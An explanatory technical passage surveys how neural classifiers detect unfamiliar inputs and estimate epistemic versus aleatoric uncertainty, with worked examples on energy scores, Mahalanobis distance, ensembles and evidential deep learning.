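Garov and Chaudhuri's nearest-neighbour detector needs a distance that separates familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones, and distances between pixels rarely do. Training a classifier produces another set of numbers to compare. A neural network passes an image through a series of layers, each of which computes new numbers from the ones before. The second-to-last layer outputs a list of numbers z, called features. The final layer computes one number for each class, called a logit, by taking a weighted sum of the features and adding a constant:

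f_c = w_c · z + b_c.

The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

p_c = exp(f_c) / Σ exp(f_j).

Training adjusts the weights in every layer to raise the probability of the correct class on the training examples. The features are therefore whatever numbers help tell the known classes apart. After training, developers can compute output scores from the logits and probabilities, or feature scores from the features, without changing the network.

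### Output scores

Suppose a classifier of cats, dogs and trucks gives an image the logits 5, 2 and 1. Dividing their exponentials (148.4, 7.4 and 2.7) by their sum, 158.5, gives probabilities of 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. One minus the highest probability gives an uncertainty score of 0.064. Entropy, which Shahbazi and Asudeh applied to neighbours' labels, is another score computed from these probabilities, and it also depends on how the remaining probability is divided between the other two classes. The entropy here, −Σ p_c ln p_c, is 0.27, and the maximum for three classes is ln 3 ≈ 1.10.

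Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a third score, the energy:

E = −ln Σ exp(f_j).

The energy for this image is −ln 158.5 = −5.07. A higher energy is a stronger warning. The table compares the three scores for this image and two others.

| Logits (cat, dog, truck) | Highest probability | Entropy | Energy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 5, 2, 1 | 0.936 | 0.27 | −5.07 |
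| 2, −1, −2 | 0.936 | 0.27 | −2.07 |
| 5, 4.8, 1 | 0.544 | 0.74 | −5.61 |

Each logit in the second row is 3 lower than in the first. Subtracting the same number from every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only the energy differs. In the third row, the dog logit is almost as large as the cat logit. The highest probability and the entropy both give a stronger warning than in the first row, while the energy gives a weaker one. The first two scores measure whether one known class clearly stands out, and the energy measures whether the logits are large.

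Liu and colleagues give a real pair of images resembling the first two rows. A network trained on CIFAR-10 gave a highest probability of 1.0 to a CIFAR-10 photograph and 0.99 to a picture of a house number, but the energies were −11.19 and −7.11. They also tested the network on six unfamiliar image collections, setting the threshold for each score to accept 95% of familiar images. On average, 51% of the unfamiliar images were accepted using the highest probability, and 33% using the energy. Using the energy raised the average AUROC only from 0.909 to 0.919, and lowered it on two of the six collections.

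Liu and colleagues also argue that the energy is aligned with the density of the inputs, but training doesn't guarantee this. The usual training loss is −ln p for the correct class, so if the image shows a cat, the loss is 0.066 in each of the first two rows of the table, although the energies differ by 3. Trained networks may in practice give familiar images larger logits, but developers have to check this by experiment.

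### Feature scores

The Mahalanobis distance compares an image's features with the centre of each known class. Let μ_c be the average features of the training images in class c, and let Σ be the covariance matrix, which records how much the features vary within a class and how they vary together. The score is

d²(z) = min over c of (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c).

Suppose there are two uncorrelated features with variances of 4 and 0.25, and the nearest class centre is at (0, 0). The points (2, 0) and (0, 2) are both two units from the centre, but the first has a score of 4/4 = 1 and the second has a score of 4/0.25 = 16. The scores differ because training images often differ by two units in the first feature but almost never by that much in the second. Leverage measures distance from the average training input in much the same way.

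The distance to the k-th nearest training example can also use features instead of raw inputs. Unlike the Mahalanobis distance, this nearest-neighbour score makes no assumption about the shape of a class. If the training cats form two equal groups, with features near −3 and +3, an image at 0 is at the class average and has a Mahalanobis distance of zero, but it is about three units from any training cat. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far the features are from the nearest class centre, relative to the usual spread, while the nearest-neighbour score measures how close they are to the features of actual training images.

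Feature scores can detect differences that have no effect on the output. *CORE* (2026) calls this a blind spot of output scores, which depend only on the part of the features that the final layer uses. ResNet-50, a common image network, computes 2,048 features for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Its features can therefore change in at least 1,048 independent directions without changing any logit. An unfamiliar image whose features differ from those of a training image only in these directions gets the same output as that training image.

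### Rising confidence far from the data

An early theorem in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) identified inputs on which the highest probability must fail as a warning. The theorem concerns networks built from ReLU units, which output the larger of 0 and their input. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions with flat sides. Within each region, every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant.

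If an input x is multiplied by a growing number α, αx eventually enters a region that it never leaves, because there are finitely many regions. From then on, each logit changes at a constant rate. The gap between the fastest-growing logit and the others increases without limit, so the probability of its class tends to 1. The theorem holds for almost every starting input, provided that no two classes have the same rates of change in any region.

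For example, suppose the three logits in the outermost region are 0.5α, 0.3α and 0.1α. The highest probability is 0.40 at α = 1, 0.87 at α = 10 and 0.998 at α = 30. The energy falls from −1.41 to −5.14 and −15.00, so both scores make the input look more familiar as it moves away from the data. Feature scores work better here. Because the final layer is linear, the logits can grow apart without limit only if the features also grow without limit, which takes them far from the features of any training image.

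The theorem is less relevant to photographs, because pixel values have a minimum and a maximum, so an image can't move indefinitely far from the training data. Hein and colleagues acknowledge this but note that networks are also overconfident within those limits. To reduce this overconfidence, they trained networks on noise images as well as real ones, with equal probabilities for all classes as the target for the noise. In a stronger version, they searched near each noise image for the variation that produced the highest confidence and trained on that. They report lower confidence on noise and on unrelated kinds of image, with similar accuracy on the original task. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) later proved that adding a specially constructed class prevents arbitrarily high confidence in the original classes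 far from the data, because the added class's probability dominates theirs there.

### The argument that detectors answer the wrong question

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) makes a broader criticism that also applies close to the training data. A detector should determine whether an input comes from a different source than the training data. Li and colleagues argue that feature scores instead measure how atypical the features are, and output scores measure doubt about which known class to choose. They count the energy as an output score, although it can be low when two known classes are nearly tied, as the third row of the table above shows.

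Li and colleagues' main experiment on feature scores used four networks trained on ImageNet, two ResNets and two vision transformers. The unfamiliar images came from three collections: ImageNet-OOD (objects outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes), Textures (surface patterns), and iNaturalist (plants and animals). For each pairing of network and collection, they trained an "oracle", a linear classifier that learns to separate familiar from unfamiliar images using the features of both. A real detector has no unfamiliar examples to learn from, so the oracle's AUROC estimates the best that a feature score could achieve.

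On the harder collections, even the oracle could not separate the two kinds of image cleanly. Li and colleagues call the shortfall irreducible, which is slightly too strong. A nonlinear classifier might find differences that a linear one misses in the same features, so the oracle's result is only an estimate of the best separation those features allow.

A second source of error is that the Mahalanobis distance includes every feature, relevant or not. Suppose a network computes 200 independent features, each with a standard deviation of 1 on familiar images, and an unfamiliar kind of image shifts one of them by 5. A distance computed from that feature alone would have an AUROC above 0.999. With all 200 features, the squared distance averages 200 on familiar images and 225 on unfamiliar ones, but its standard deviation is about 20 in each group, so the AUROC drops to about 0.80.

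To measure this effect, Li and colleagues ran principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of points varies most, on the familiar and unfamiliar features together. They kept the leading 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions, choosing the number that gave the Mahalanobis distance its highest AUROC. This raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. For the vision transformers, it closed nearly all of the gap between the Mahalanobis distance and the oracle.

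A developer could not have made this selection in advance, because it used the unfamiliar images. The useful directions also differ between collections. For one of the vision transformers, Li and colleagues chose the best 32 directions for detecting ImageNet-OOD. Using only those directions improved detection of ImageNet-OOD but made detection of Textures and iNaturalist significantly worse.

Sometimes the features hardly differ between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Li and colleagues trained a small ResNet on three CIFAR-10 classes, airplanes, cats and trucks, and it classified 95% of test images correctly. But the Mahalanobis distance separated images of dogs from the familiar images with an AUROC of just 0.537. The dogs' features overlapped almost completely with the cats'. The network could tell cats from airplanes and trucks without any feature that distinguishes cats from dogs, so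 training didn't push it to learn one.

Output scores cannot recover a difference that is missing from the features. They are also unreliable when familiar images are ambiguous. Many ImageNet photographs contain objects from several classes, so the classifier splits its probability between correct answers. When Li and colleagues used output scores to separate these photographs from ImageNet-OOD, the AUROC was only around 0.6.

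Conversely, unfamiliar images can receive confident outputs. For the "striped" patterns in Textures, the output scores did about as well as guessing. A small network trained on cars and trucks classified dogs as trucks as confidently as it classified real trucks. Li and colleagues also tested 14 networks on the three unfamiliar collections, again with thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images. Thresholds on the highest probability accepted an average of 66.5% of the unfamiliar images.

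The results for text were similar. BART, a language model fine-tuned to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, was 96.3% accurate on the kind of data it was trained on. At least 95% of examples from SNLI, which is based on image captions, passed the same kind of threshold on the output scores, as did 83% to 88% of those from QNLI, which is based on questions about Wikipedia. But SNLI uses the same three answers as the training data, so this is an input shift. BART may label many SNLI pairs correctly, so a high acceptance rate for them is not necessarily a fault.

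### Adding outliers, scale or a generative model

One response is to give the network examples of unfamiliar inputs during training. Outlier exposure adds a second term to the training loss:

loss = average of −ln p_y on familiar images + λ × average of −(1/K) Σ ln p_c on outliers,

where y is the correct class, K is the number of classes and λ sets the weight of the second term. That term is smallest when the probabilities on the outliers are equal. Liu and colleagues developed a version that penalises high energy on familiar images and low energy on outliers. In their CIFAR-10 experiment, the average share of unfamiliar images accepted was 8.5% with outlier exposure and 3.3% with the energy version, compared with 33% for the energy score without outliers.

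These are large gains, but they depend on which outliers are used in training. Liu and colleagues used 80 Million Tiny Images, a huge and varied web collection that probably includes pictures resembling those in the test collections. When Li and colleagues tried outlier exposure on CIFAR-10 with a different set of outliers, it improved detection of most new-class images but not of handwritten digits, which look very different from photographs.

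It also reduced accuracy on input shifts, such as blurred images or photographs of the same classes from other collections, by over 10%. A user would get better warnings about new classes but fewer correct outputs. This may be worthwhile for a system that passes doubtful cases to a specialist, but less so for one that has to work with many different cameras.

Another option is to use the outliers as examples of an extra class. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the "other" class. The network recognised bottles and cans as "other", but it did poorly on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines than to cups.

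Larger networks trained on more varied data do better because they learn more features that happen to separate new classes from known ones. At the 95% threshold, the energy score accepted 78% of ImageNet-OOD images with ResNet-50 and 47% with the largest version of DINOv2, a vision transformer pretrained on a vast collection of unlabeled images. Even with that version of DINOv2, Li and colleagues' oracle had an AUROC below 95%, and the best practical score did worse.

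Some of the benefit attributed to pretraining may arise because the pretraining data included the supposedly unfamiliar classes. Li and colleagues compared 54 networks and found a jump in detection for those pretrained on the full ImageNet collection of about 21,000 classes, which is also the source of the ImageNet-OOD images.

Li and colleagues also argue that a better model of the familiar data would not solve the problem. Suppose familiar inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and unfamiliar inputs follow one with mean 2 and the same standard deviation. The ratio of the unfamiliar density to the familiar one is exp(2x − 2), so the best detector gives higher scores to larger values of x, and its AUROC is 0.92. A detector that uses the exact density of the familiar inputs flags values far from 0 in either direction, and its AUROC is 0.86. It gives a high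 score to x = −2.5, although that value is about 1,100 times as likely under the familiar distribution as under the unfamiliar one.

A model that fits the data less well can be a better detector. If the model's mean is wrongly set far below zero, low density again corresponds to large x, and the AUROC returns to 0.92. Li and colleagues found the same tendency in ResNet-50's features. The Mahalanobis distance corresponds to a density model with one bell-shaped cluster per class. When they gradually replaced that model's measured covariance with the identity matrix, it fitted familiar images less well but detected ImageNet-OOD better at every step.

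Newer generative models still have this difficulty. Diffusion models learn to restore images that have had noise added, and their restoration error can serve as a score. A diffusion transformer trained on ImageNet detected iNaturalist images fairly well, but it failed badly on Textures because it often restored the patterns accurately without having trained on them.

Zhang and Wischik argue in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* that the ratio of densities is the principled quantity. Computing it requires an assumption about what unfamiliar inputs look like. Auxiliary outliers can supply that assumption, which helps explain why they work and why they work best on inputs that resemble them.

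### What the newer evidence adds

Li and colleagues' argument is compatible with the scores being useful. A score can measure something other than its intended target and still give the right warning most of the time, and many comparisons find high AUROCs. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 versions of ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet with different methods, using eight unfamiliar image collections.

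To check whether detectors simply pick out images that the network gets wrong, they also separated the familiar images it classified correctly from those it misclassified. The table gives the average AUROC for three of the scores. GRAM is a feature score that uses statistics from both earlier and later layers of the network.

| Score | Correct vs misclassified familiar images | Correct familiar vs unfamiliar | Misclassified familiar vs unfamiliar |
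|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Highest probability | 0.848 | 0.907 | 0.677 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.632 | 0.891 | 0.840 |
| GRAM | 0.500 | 0.897 | 0.897 |

The highest probability is good at finding mistakes, but it often fails to distinguish a misclassified familiar image from an unfamiliar one, as Li and colleagues' account predicts. GRAM detects unfamiliar images equally well whether or not the network classifies the familiar ones correctly, so it does more than find errors. For the same reason, it is no better than guessing at telling correct outputs on familiar images from wrong ones. The choice between these scores depends on whether a developer needs to detect wrong outputs or unfamiliar images.

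The results also depend on how the network was trained. More accurate networks tended to detect unfamiliar images better up to the accuracy of the standard ResNet-50, and slightly worse beyond it. Some training methods that raise accuracy also compress the features, which increases the overlap between familiar and unfamiliar images. Several detectors worked best on the standard network, probably because they were developed on it. For networks with heavily modified training, Krumpl and colleagues recommend scores based on distances or feature statistics, such as nearest neighbour and GRAM.

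The success of GRAM suggests that some of the error Li and colleagues call irreducible comes from using only the final features, which can lose differences that earlier layers retain. *Representation Trajectories Matters* (2026) finds that in DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, the overlap between familiar and unfamiliar images increases at the last layer. Fewer unfamiliar images were accepted when the scores included information about how the features change from layer to layer, in 135 of 160 comparisons for the nearest-neighbour score and 150 of 160 for a variant of the Mahalanobis distance.

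Practical scores fall short of an oracle in other settings too. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, studies how a network's features respond when parts of the network are switched off. In 19 settings covering images, documents and text, the oracle, a linear classifier with access to unfamiliar examples, separated them from familiar ones with AUROCs from 0.87 to 1.00. No detector without such access matched it.

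The gap varied greatly. The Mahalanobis distance alone detected memos with an AUROC of 0.937 for a document classifier that had never trained on them, compared with 0.985 for the classifier that had examples. For newsgroup posts about Mac hardware, the detectors without examples scored between 0.51 and 0.60, while the classifier with examples reached 0.882. Balachandran traced one apparent failure, an AUROC of 0.326, to a faulty test in which the "unfamiliar" memos had been in the training data.

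### Comparing an image with names

Vision-language models let a developer describe the alternatives in words. CLIP, the best known, learned from pairs of images and captions to turn both into lists of numbers that are similar when the image and text match. It can classify an image without further training by comparing it with a short phrase for each class and choosing the closest. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) describes maximum concept matching, a score that applies softmax to these similarities using only the known class names. This score has the same limitation as the highest probability, because an image can match one known name much better than the others and still show something else.

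Negative labels address this by adding names of things outside the known classes, as *Debiased Negative Mining Improves Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* (2026) explains. Suppose the known classes are "cat" and "dog", and a photograph of a camel has scaled similarities of 20 to "cat" and 22 to "dog". Softmax over these two names gives "dog" a probability of 0.88. Adding the negative labels "camel" and "truck", with similarities of 26 and 15, lowers the combined probability of the two known names from 1 to 0.02, a strong sign that the photograph shows neither a cat nor a dog.

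On ImageNet-54, *Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports AUROCs for CLIP of 0.815 with the energy score, 0.934 with maximum concept matching and 0.969 with negative labels. The negative-label result partly answers Li and colleagues, because the score compares the image with other labels as well as the known classes. But the improvement comes from information outside the classifier's training set. CLIP can recognise a camel because its pretraining captions described camels, and the developer has to include "camel", or something close to it, in the list of negative labels.

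The choice of model also matters. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026) finds that rankings of such detectors do not carry over from one task to another. With maximum concept matching, CLIP and the newer SigLIP2 ranked in one order on handwritten digits and in the opposite order on most of the tests with 200 ImageNet classes.

Choosing the negative labels involves a compromise. *NegAS* (2026), which applies the method to finding objects within images, uses a language model to generate candidate names and discards those too similar to a known class, such as "school bus" for bus and "sofa" for couch. Keeping these names could cause false alarms on ordinary buses and couches. But without them, an unfamiliar object that closely resembles a known class may have no better match on the list and is then likely to pass as familiar.

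## Can a model tell lack of data from noise?

Suppose a classifier gives a lesion a 50% probability of each of two diagnoses. Its training data may contain many similar lesions, half with each diagnosis, or no similar lesions. More examples of such lesions would help only in the second case. Epistemic uncertainty, the kind that more data would remove, is therefore usually proposed as a measure of data support. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (Manchingal, 2025) defines it as the uncertainty that comes from limited, biased or incomplete training data.

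Both probabilities are 50% in both situations, so no score computed from them alone can tell the situations apart. Many methods instead compare the predictions of several models that all fit the training data.

### Ensembles and Bayesian approximations

An ensemble is a group of models trained separately for the same task. The members usually share their architecture and training data, but differ in their random starting weights and the order of their training examples. For example, the benchmark in *probly* (2026) trains ten copies of a network and averages their probabilities. Researchers hope the members will agree where the data determine the answer and disagree elsewhere.

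Bayesian methods begin with a prior p(θ), a distribution that describes which weights θ are plausible before training. The training data D turn it into a posterior:

p(θ | D) ∝ p(D | θ) p(θ).

The prediction is an average over all possible weights, each counted in proportion to its posterior probability. A Gaussian process allows an exact calculation of this kind for regression, but a large neural network does not, so developers use approximations. Monte Carlo dropout runs the same input through one network several times, switching off a different random set of units each time. The Laplace approximation places a bell-shaped distribution around the trained weights that is wider in directions where changing the weights hardly affects the fit. Both methods produce a collection of predictions, as an ensemble does.

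### Splitting the entropy

Let p₁, …, p_M be the probabilities from M members and p̄ their average. The entropy of the average splits into two parts:

H(p̄) = (1/M) Σ H(p_m) + I.

Developers read the first part, the average entropy of the members, as aleatoric uncertainty. They read the remainder, I, which measures disagreement between the members, as epistemic uncertainty. I is the mutual information between the label and the choice of member, or how much one would learn about the label, on average, by finding out which member was right. With logarithms to base 2, all three quantities are in bits. The table shows three cases with two members and two possible answers, A and B, where B is correct.

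| Probability of A from each member | Total entropy | Average member entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% and 50% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 100% and 0% | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 99% and 99% | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |

The first two rows have the same average prediction, so only the split of the total uncertainty distinguishes them. Milder differences between members add little to the total. If two members give A probabilities of 90% and 60%, the total uncertainty is 0.81 bits, and disagreement accounts for only 0.09 bits of it.

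When both members give 99% to A, every score in the row is low and the output is wrong. Members can agree on a wrong answer because they share training labels or an architecture. If experts mislabelled one kind of lesion, every member learns from the same wrong labels. For an architectural limitation, suppose the true relation is y = x² for inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, and every member is a straight line. With plenty of data, all of them converge to y = x − 1/6, even if each has its own training sample. At x = 0 they agree on about −0.17, although the true value is 0.

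Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, propose a definition of epistemic uncertainty that includes this kind of error. They average the model's error over all the relations that remain plausible given the data, and subtract the part that comes from noise. For squared error, the result is

(variance of the plausible true values) + (their mean − the model's prediction)².

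If the plausible values at some input have a mean of 10 and a variance of 1, and the model predicts 13, its epistemic uncertainty is 1 + 9 = 10. An ensemble whose members all predict 13 has an estimated epistemic uncertainty of zero. Calculating the 9, the squared difference between the prediction and the mean, requires knowing which relations are plausible, and a developer who knew that would have used it to build a better model. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) classes doubt about whether the variables, categories and type of model are adequate separately, as ontological uncertainty.

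### How far a prediction depends on the training run

Miller and Blume (2026), in *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, measured how much predictions for individual patients change when developers retrain a model. They trained each model 100 times on samples of 500 or 5,000 cases and applied every version to the same 10,000 test cases. In some experiments they drew a new training sample for each run, and in others they kept the sample fixed and changed only the random seed, which determines a network's starting weights and the order of the examples. The models were neural networks and several forms of logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability.

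For each patient, Miller and Blume recorded the width of the range containing the middle 95% of the 100 predicted risks. They also recorded the flip rate, the share of pairs of training runs that put the patient on opposite sides of a treatment threshold. If 72 of the 100 models recommend treatment and 28 do not, the flip rate is 2 × 72 × 28 / (100 × 99), or 41%.

They began with simulated data, for which the true risks are known. The table shows the results for cases with a true risk between 40% and 50%, just below the threshold of about 53%. The network has two hidden layers, and the logistic regression uses a solver with no random steps.

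| What changed between runs | Training cases | Range, logistic | Range, network | Flip rate, logistic | Flip rate, network |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Training sample | 500 | 26.0 points | 49.1 points | 30.4% | 39.8% |
| Training sample | 5,000 | 8.1 points | 15.4 points | 10.4% | 15.5% |
| Seed only | 500 | 0 | 13.7 points | 0 | 6.2% |
| Seed only | 5,000 | 0 | 9.3 points | 0 | 6.9% |

Average performance gave almost no hint of these differences. With new samples of 500 cases, logistic regression was 73.4% accurate and the network 73.0%.

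For the smaller samples, the range from changing only the seed is less than a third as wide as the range from new training data. At 5,000 cases it is about 60% as wide. Miller and Blume describe the two as comparable, which is too strong for the smaller samples. Members of an ensemble usually differ only in their seeds. With 500 cases, such an ensemble of networks would greatly understate how much the prediction depends on which patients were in the sample. An ensemble of these logistic regressions would show no disagreement, although a new sample could move the predicted risk by 26 points.

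The training method also contributes to the disagreement. When Miller and Blume fitted logistic regression by stochastic gradient descent, which uses the examples in random order, the seed-only range at 5,000 cases was 10.5 points, slightly wider than the network's. Some of the disagreement in an ensemble may therefore come from the randomness of training and have little to do with what the data leave undetermined.

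They repeated the experiment with records from GUSTO-I, a trial that enrolled 41,021 heart-attack patients in 15 countries between 1990 and 1993 (*A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance*, 2026). The models predicted death within 30 days, which happened to about 7% of patients, and the treatment threshold was also near 7%. The networks' predictions again varied more than those of logistic regression, but much of this variation was among high-risk patients, whose predictions stayed above the threshold. The recommendation changes when a patient's predicted risk ranges from 6% to 8%, but not when it ranges from 30% to 50%.

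### Do the two parts measure different things?

If the entropy split works, each part should respond to its own kind of uncertainty. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) tested this on ImageNet and CIFAR-10 using rank correlation, which is 1 if two scores put the images in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. For all twelve methods that produce both parts, the rank correlation between the two parts on ImageNet was at least 0.78 and as high as 0.99. On CIFAR-10 it was at least 0.93 for eleven of the twelve.

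Some correlation is unavoidable because ImageNet contains relatively few ambiguous images, so a model also has less data on them. Mucsányi and colleagues estimated that this accounts for a correlation of at most 0.45. The formula probably contributes too, because it computes both parts from the same probabilities. If every member assigns nearly all its probability to the same class, both parts must be close to zero.

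The aleatoric and epistemic scores were also poorly matched to their intended uses. *Position* (2025), which calls for a reassessment of uncertainty research for language-model agents, cites results in which aleatoric scores detected unfamiliar inputs about as well as epistemic scores. Epistemic scores also predicted which images human annotators disagreed about roughly as well as aleatoric scores did.

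Wizgall and colleagues, one of whom also worked on the 2024 benchmark, later got results more favourable to separating epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. They took the inputs from 13 real data sets and generated the answers themselves, so they could calculate the true uncertainty of each kind. They tested 17 methods on 312 regression tasks. The rank correlation between estimated and true values ranged from 0.16 to 0.69 for epistemic uncertainty and from 0.42 to 0.86 for aleatoric uncertainty. The two best methods used Gaussian processes.

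If epistemic uncertainty means only the variance of the plausible values, the true epistemic and aleatoric uncertainties in these tasks had an average correlation of 0.42. The two scores from an ensemble of networks were less correlated than the quantities they estimate, at 0.36. One tree-based method's scores had a correlation of 1.00, so they always ranked the inputs identically. When the definition of epistemic uncertainty also included the model's own error, most methods' scores were more strongly correlated than the true values.

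The earlier findings still stand, because Wizgall and colleagues tested only regression and Mucsányi and colleagues tested only classification. But these findings show that a high correlation between the scores is weak evidence of failure unless we know how correlated the true quantities are. A low correlation is also weak evidence of success, because scores generated independently at random would have a low correlation too.

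Wizgall and colleagues also checked whether detecting unfamiliar inputs is a fair test of epistemic uncertainty. They trained models on data about white wines and used the epistemic scores to pick out red ones. Red wines lie far from the training data, and most methods found them easily, with an AUROC of 0.979 for one of the two best methods and 0.968 for the ensemble. They then compared only red and white wines at similar distances from the training data. The ensemble now scored highest, at 0.666, and the other method fell to 0.534, although it had tracked the true uncertainty on white wines much better than the ensemble had. A classifier trained on both colours reached 0.954, so the measurements did contain enough information to tell them apart.

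### When people disagree about the answer

To test aleatoric scores on real images, researchers need an independent measure of ambiguity, and they usually use human disagreement. Several people label the same image, and the entropy of their labels is the target for the score. If six of ten annotators label a photograph "desk" and four label it "computer", the entropy is 0.97 bits. A model that gives the labels probabilities of 60% and 40% matches the annotators exactly, but some of them will consider its answer wrong whichever label it returns.

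Disagreement of this kind can have different causes. Two doctors may disagree about a lesion that has a definite diagnosis, which a biopsy would reveal. A photograph showing both a desk and a computer has no single correct label unless the instructions specify which object counts. Collecting more photographs under the same instructions would not make one label correct, and the error rate depends on how the answers are scored. A system can return both labels or the full set of probabilities for the photograph, but for the lesion it makes sense to order the biopsy.

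Mucsányi and colleagues compared the scores with human disagreement on ImageNet. The rank correlation was between 0.37 and 0.46 for every method except the Mahalanobis distance, for which it was about zero. They regard this as an advantage, because a score that ignores ambiguity can measure unfamiliarity separately. Its rank correlation with the score from an ordinary classifier was only 0.15. The Mahalanobis distance was also the best detector of blurred and otherwise corrupted images, but it had been trained on corruptions of the same severity, following its developers' procedure. At the next level of severity, its advantage disappeared.

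### Evidential deep learning

Training and running several networks takes a lot of computation. Evidential deep learning is meant to estimate both kinds of uncertainty with one network in a single pass. The network outputs a positive number α_c for each class instead of a probability. These numbers define a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over possible sets of class probabilities. The expected probability of class c is α_c divided by the sum of all the α's. A larger sum makes the distribution narrower, which developers interpret as more evidence and less epistemic uncertainty.

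Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, worked out what several popular versions of the method learn. If the network is flexible enough and has unlimited data, training drives its output towards

α_c = 1 + p(c | x)/λ,

where p(c | x) is the true probability of class c at input x, and λ is the weight of a penalty that the developer chooses. The number of training examples does not appear in the formula.

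Suppose there are two classes with true probabilities of 90% and 10%, and λ = 0.01. The target is then α = (91, 11), which gives the first class an expected probability of 0.89 with a standard deviation of 0.03. With λ = 0.1, the target is (10, 2) and the standard deviation is 0.10. A Bayesian who started from α = (1, 1) and observed 10,000 labels at this input, 9,000 of them for the first class, would reach (9001, 1001), with a standard deviation of 0.003. The Bayesian's standard deviation keeps shrinking as labels accumulate, but the evidential target stays the same for a given λ.

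In experiments, Shen and colleagues found that the epistemic scores stayed almost constant as the training set grew, even though accuracy improved. The aleatoric scores changed with λ, although noise in the data cannot depend on a training setting. *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (2024) notes that many researchers still consider these methods state of the art for tasks such as detecting unfamiliar inputs. Shen and colleagues accept that the methods can be useful detectors, but they attribute this to training that makes the sum of the α's large on familiar inputs, much as the energy method of Liu and colleagues makes the logits large. On CIFAR-10, lowering λ, which makes that sum larger, always improved detection.

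The proposed remedy is to train several models on random subsets of the data, then train one evidential network to reproduce the spread of their predictions. This network performed best or nearly best at both detecting unfamiliar inputs and identifying wrong outputs, and its epistemic score did fall as the data grew. However, the developer must first train several models, which the evidential method was meant to avoid.

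Later tests of the original methods gave mixed results. In the ImageNet benchmark of Mucsányi and colleagues, two evidential methods were considerably better than the others at giving wrong outputs higher uncertainty than correct ones, but they lost this advantage when the methods compared had similar accuracy. In the regression benchmark of Wizgall and colleagues, an evidential network was one of the two worst methods.

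### Is the distinction itself sound?

Critics have also questioned whether there are two distinct kinds of uncertainty. A coin toss is a common example of aleatoric uncertainty, but *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out that someone who knew the coin's exact physical state could predict the result better than chance. Whether the uncertainty counts as noise therefore depends on which variables the model includes. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) accepts this point but keeps the distinction, treating it as relative to a class of models. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) goes further. It argues that researchers use "aleatoric" and "epistemic" for more than two concepts, and proposes definitions based on the decision a prediction is used to make.

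*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves that the usual definition of epistemic uncertainty, as uncertainty that more training data can reduce, contradicts its usual measure, mutual information. Suppose all the training data come from one clinic, where the labels are fair coin flips. At a second clinic every case has the same label, "yes" or "no" with equal probability, and the first clinic gives no clue as to which. The mutual information between this shared label and the next label at the second clinic is 1 bit, so by the usual measure all the uncertainty is epistemic. But by the usual definition it is not epistemic, because no amount of further data from the first clinic reduces it, although one labeled case from the second would remove it completely.

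Young therefore divides epistemic uncertainty into a part that more of the same data would remove and a part that only data from elsewhere would. In practice, the boundary between the two is gradual. If one training case in 1,000 came from the second clinic, a sample of 1,000 would miss that clinic 37% of the time, so the expected uncertainty would still be 0.37 bits.

Disagreement within an ensemble can miss this uncertainty altogether. Young studied a noisier version in which the hidden fact makes "yes" either 10% or 90% likely at the second clinic, which leaves 0.53 bits of epistemic uncertainty. The theory covers networks trained on many simulated versions of a problem, in which the hidden fact varies. The best single prediction is then 50%, and every well-trained network in the ensemble converges to it. In an experiment with eight small networks, disagreement fell from 0.33 bits early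 in training to 0.0005 bits at the end, so the entropy split classified nearly all the remaining uncertainty as noise.

An ensemble trained on one fixed data set can have the opposite problem. If each member is a linear model with two weights, and the only training example has a second input of zero, training fits the first weight to the example but never changes the second, which keeps its random starting value. If those starting values have standard deviation a, the members' predictions at the input (0, 1) have variance a². A developer who doubles a quadruples this variance without changing the data. Practical ensembles probably fall between these extremes.

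Young argues that many systems rely on the literal definition, in reply to the objection that nobody reads it that way and that "reducible" means reducible by some data, from any source. Active learning, for example, uses epistemic scores to choose which examples to label next, often from the same source as before. A developer cannot tell from a single epistemic score whether to collect more of the same data or different data.

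Other researchers defend the distinction by building models that learn the two kinds of uncertainty separately. *Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) uses separate sets of weights, training the epistemic score on prediction error and the aleatoric score on persistent disagreement over labels. On five benchmarks, this separation substantially reduced the correlation between the scores without making predictions worse. *HybridFlow* (2025) also reports low correlations for regression. In *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026), the epistemic score tracked prediction errors, while the aleatoric score was nearly the same for correct and incorrect outputs. However, the aleatoric score tracked human disagreement only on data sets that recorded it, and most data sets have just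 one label per example.

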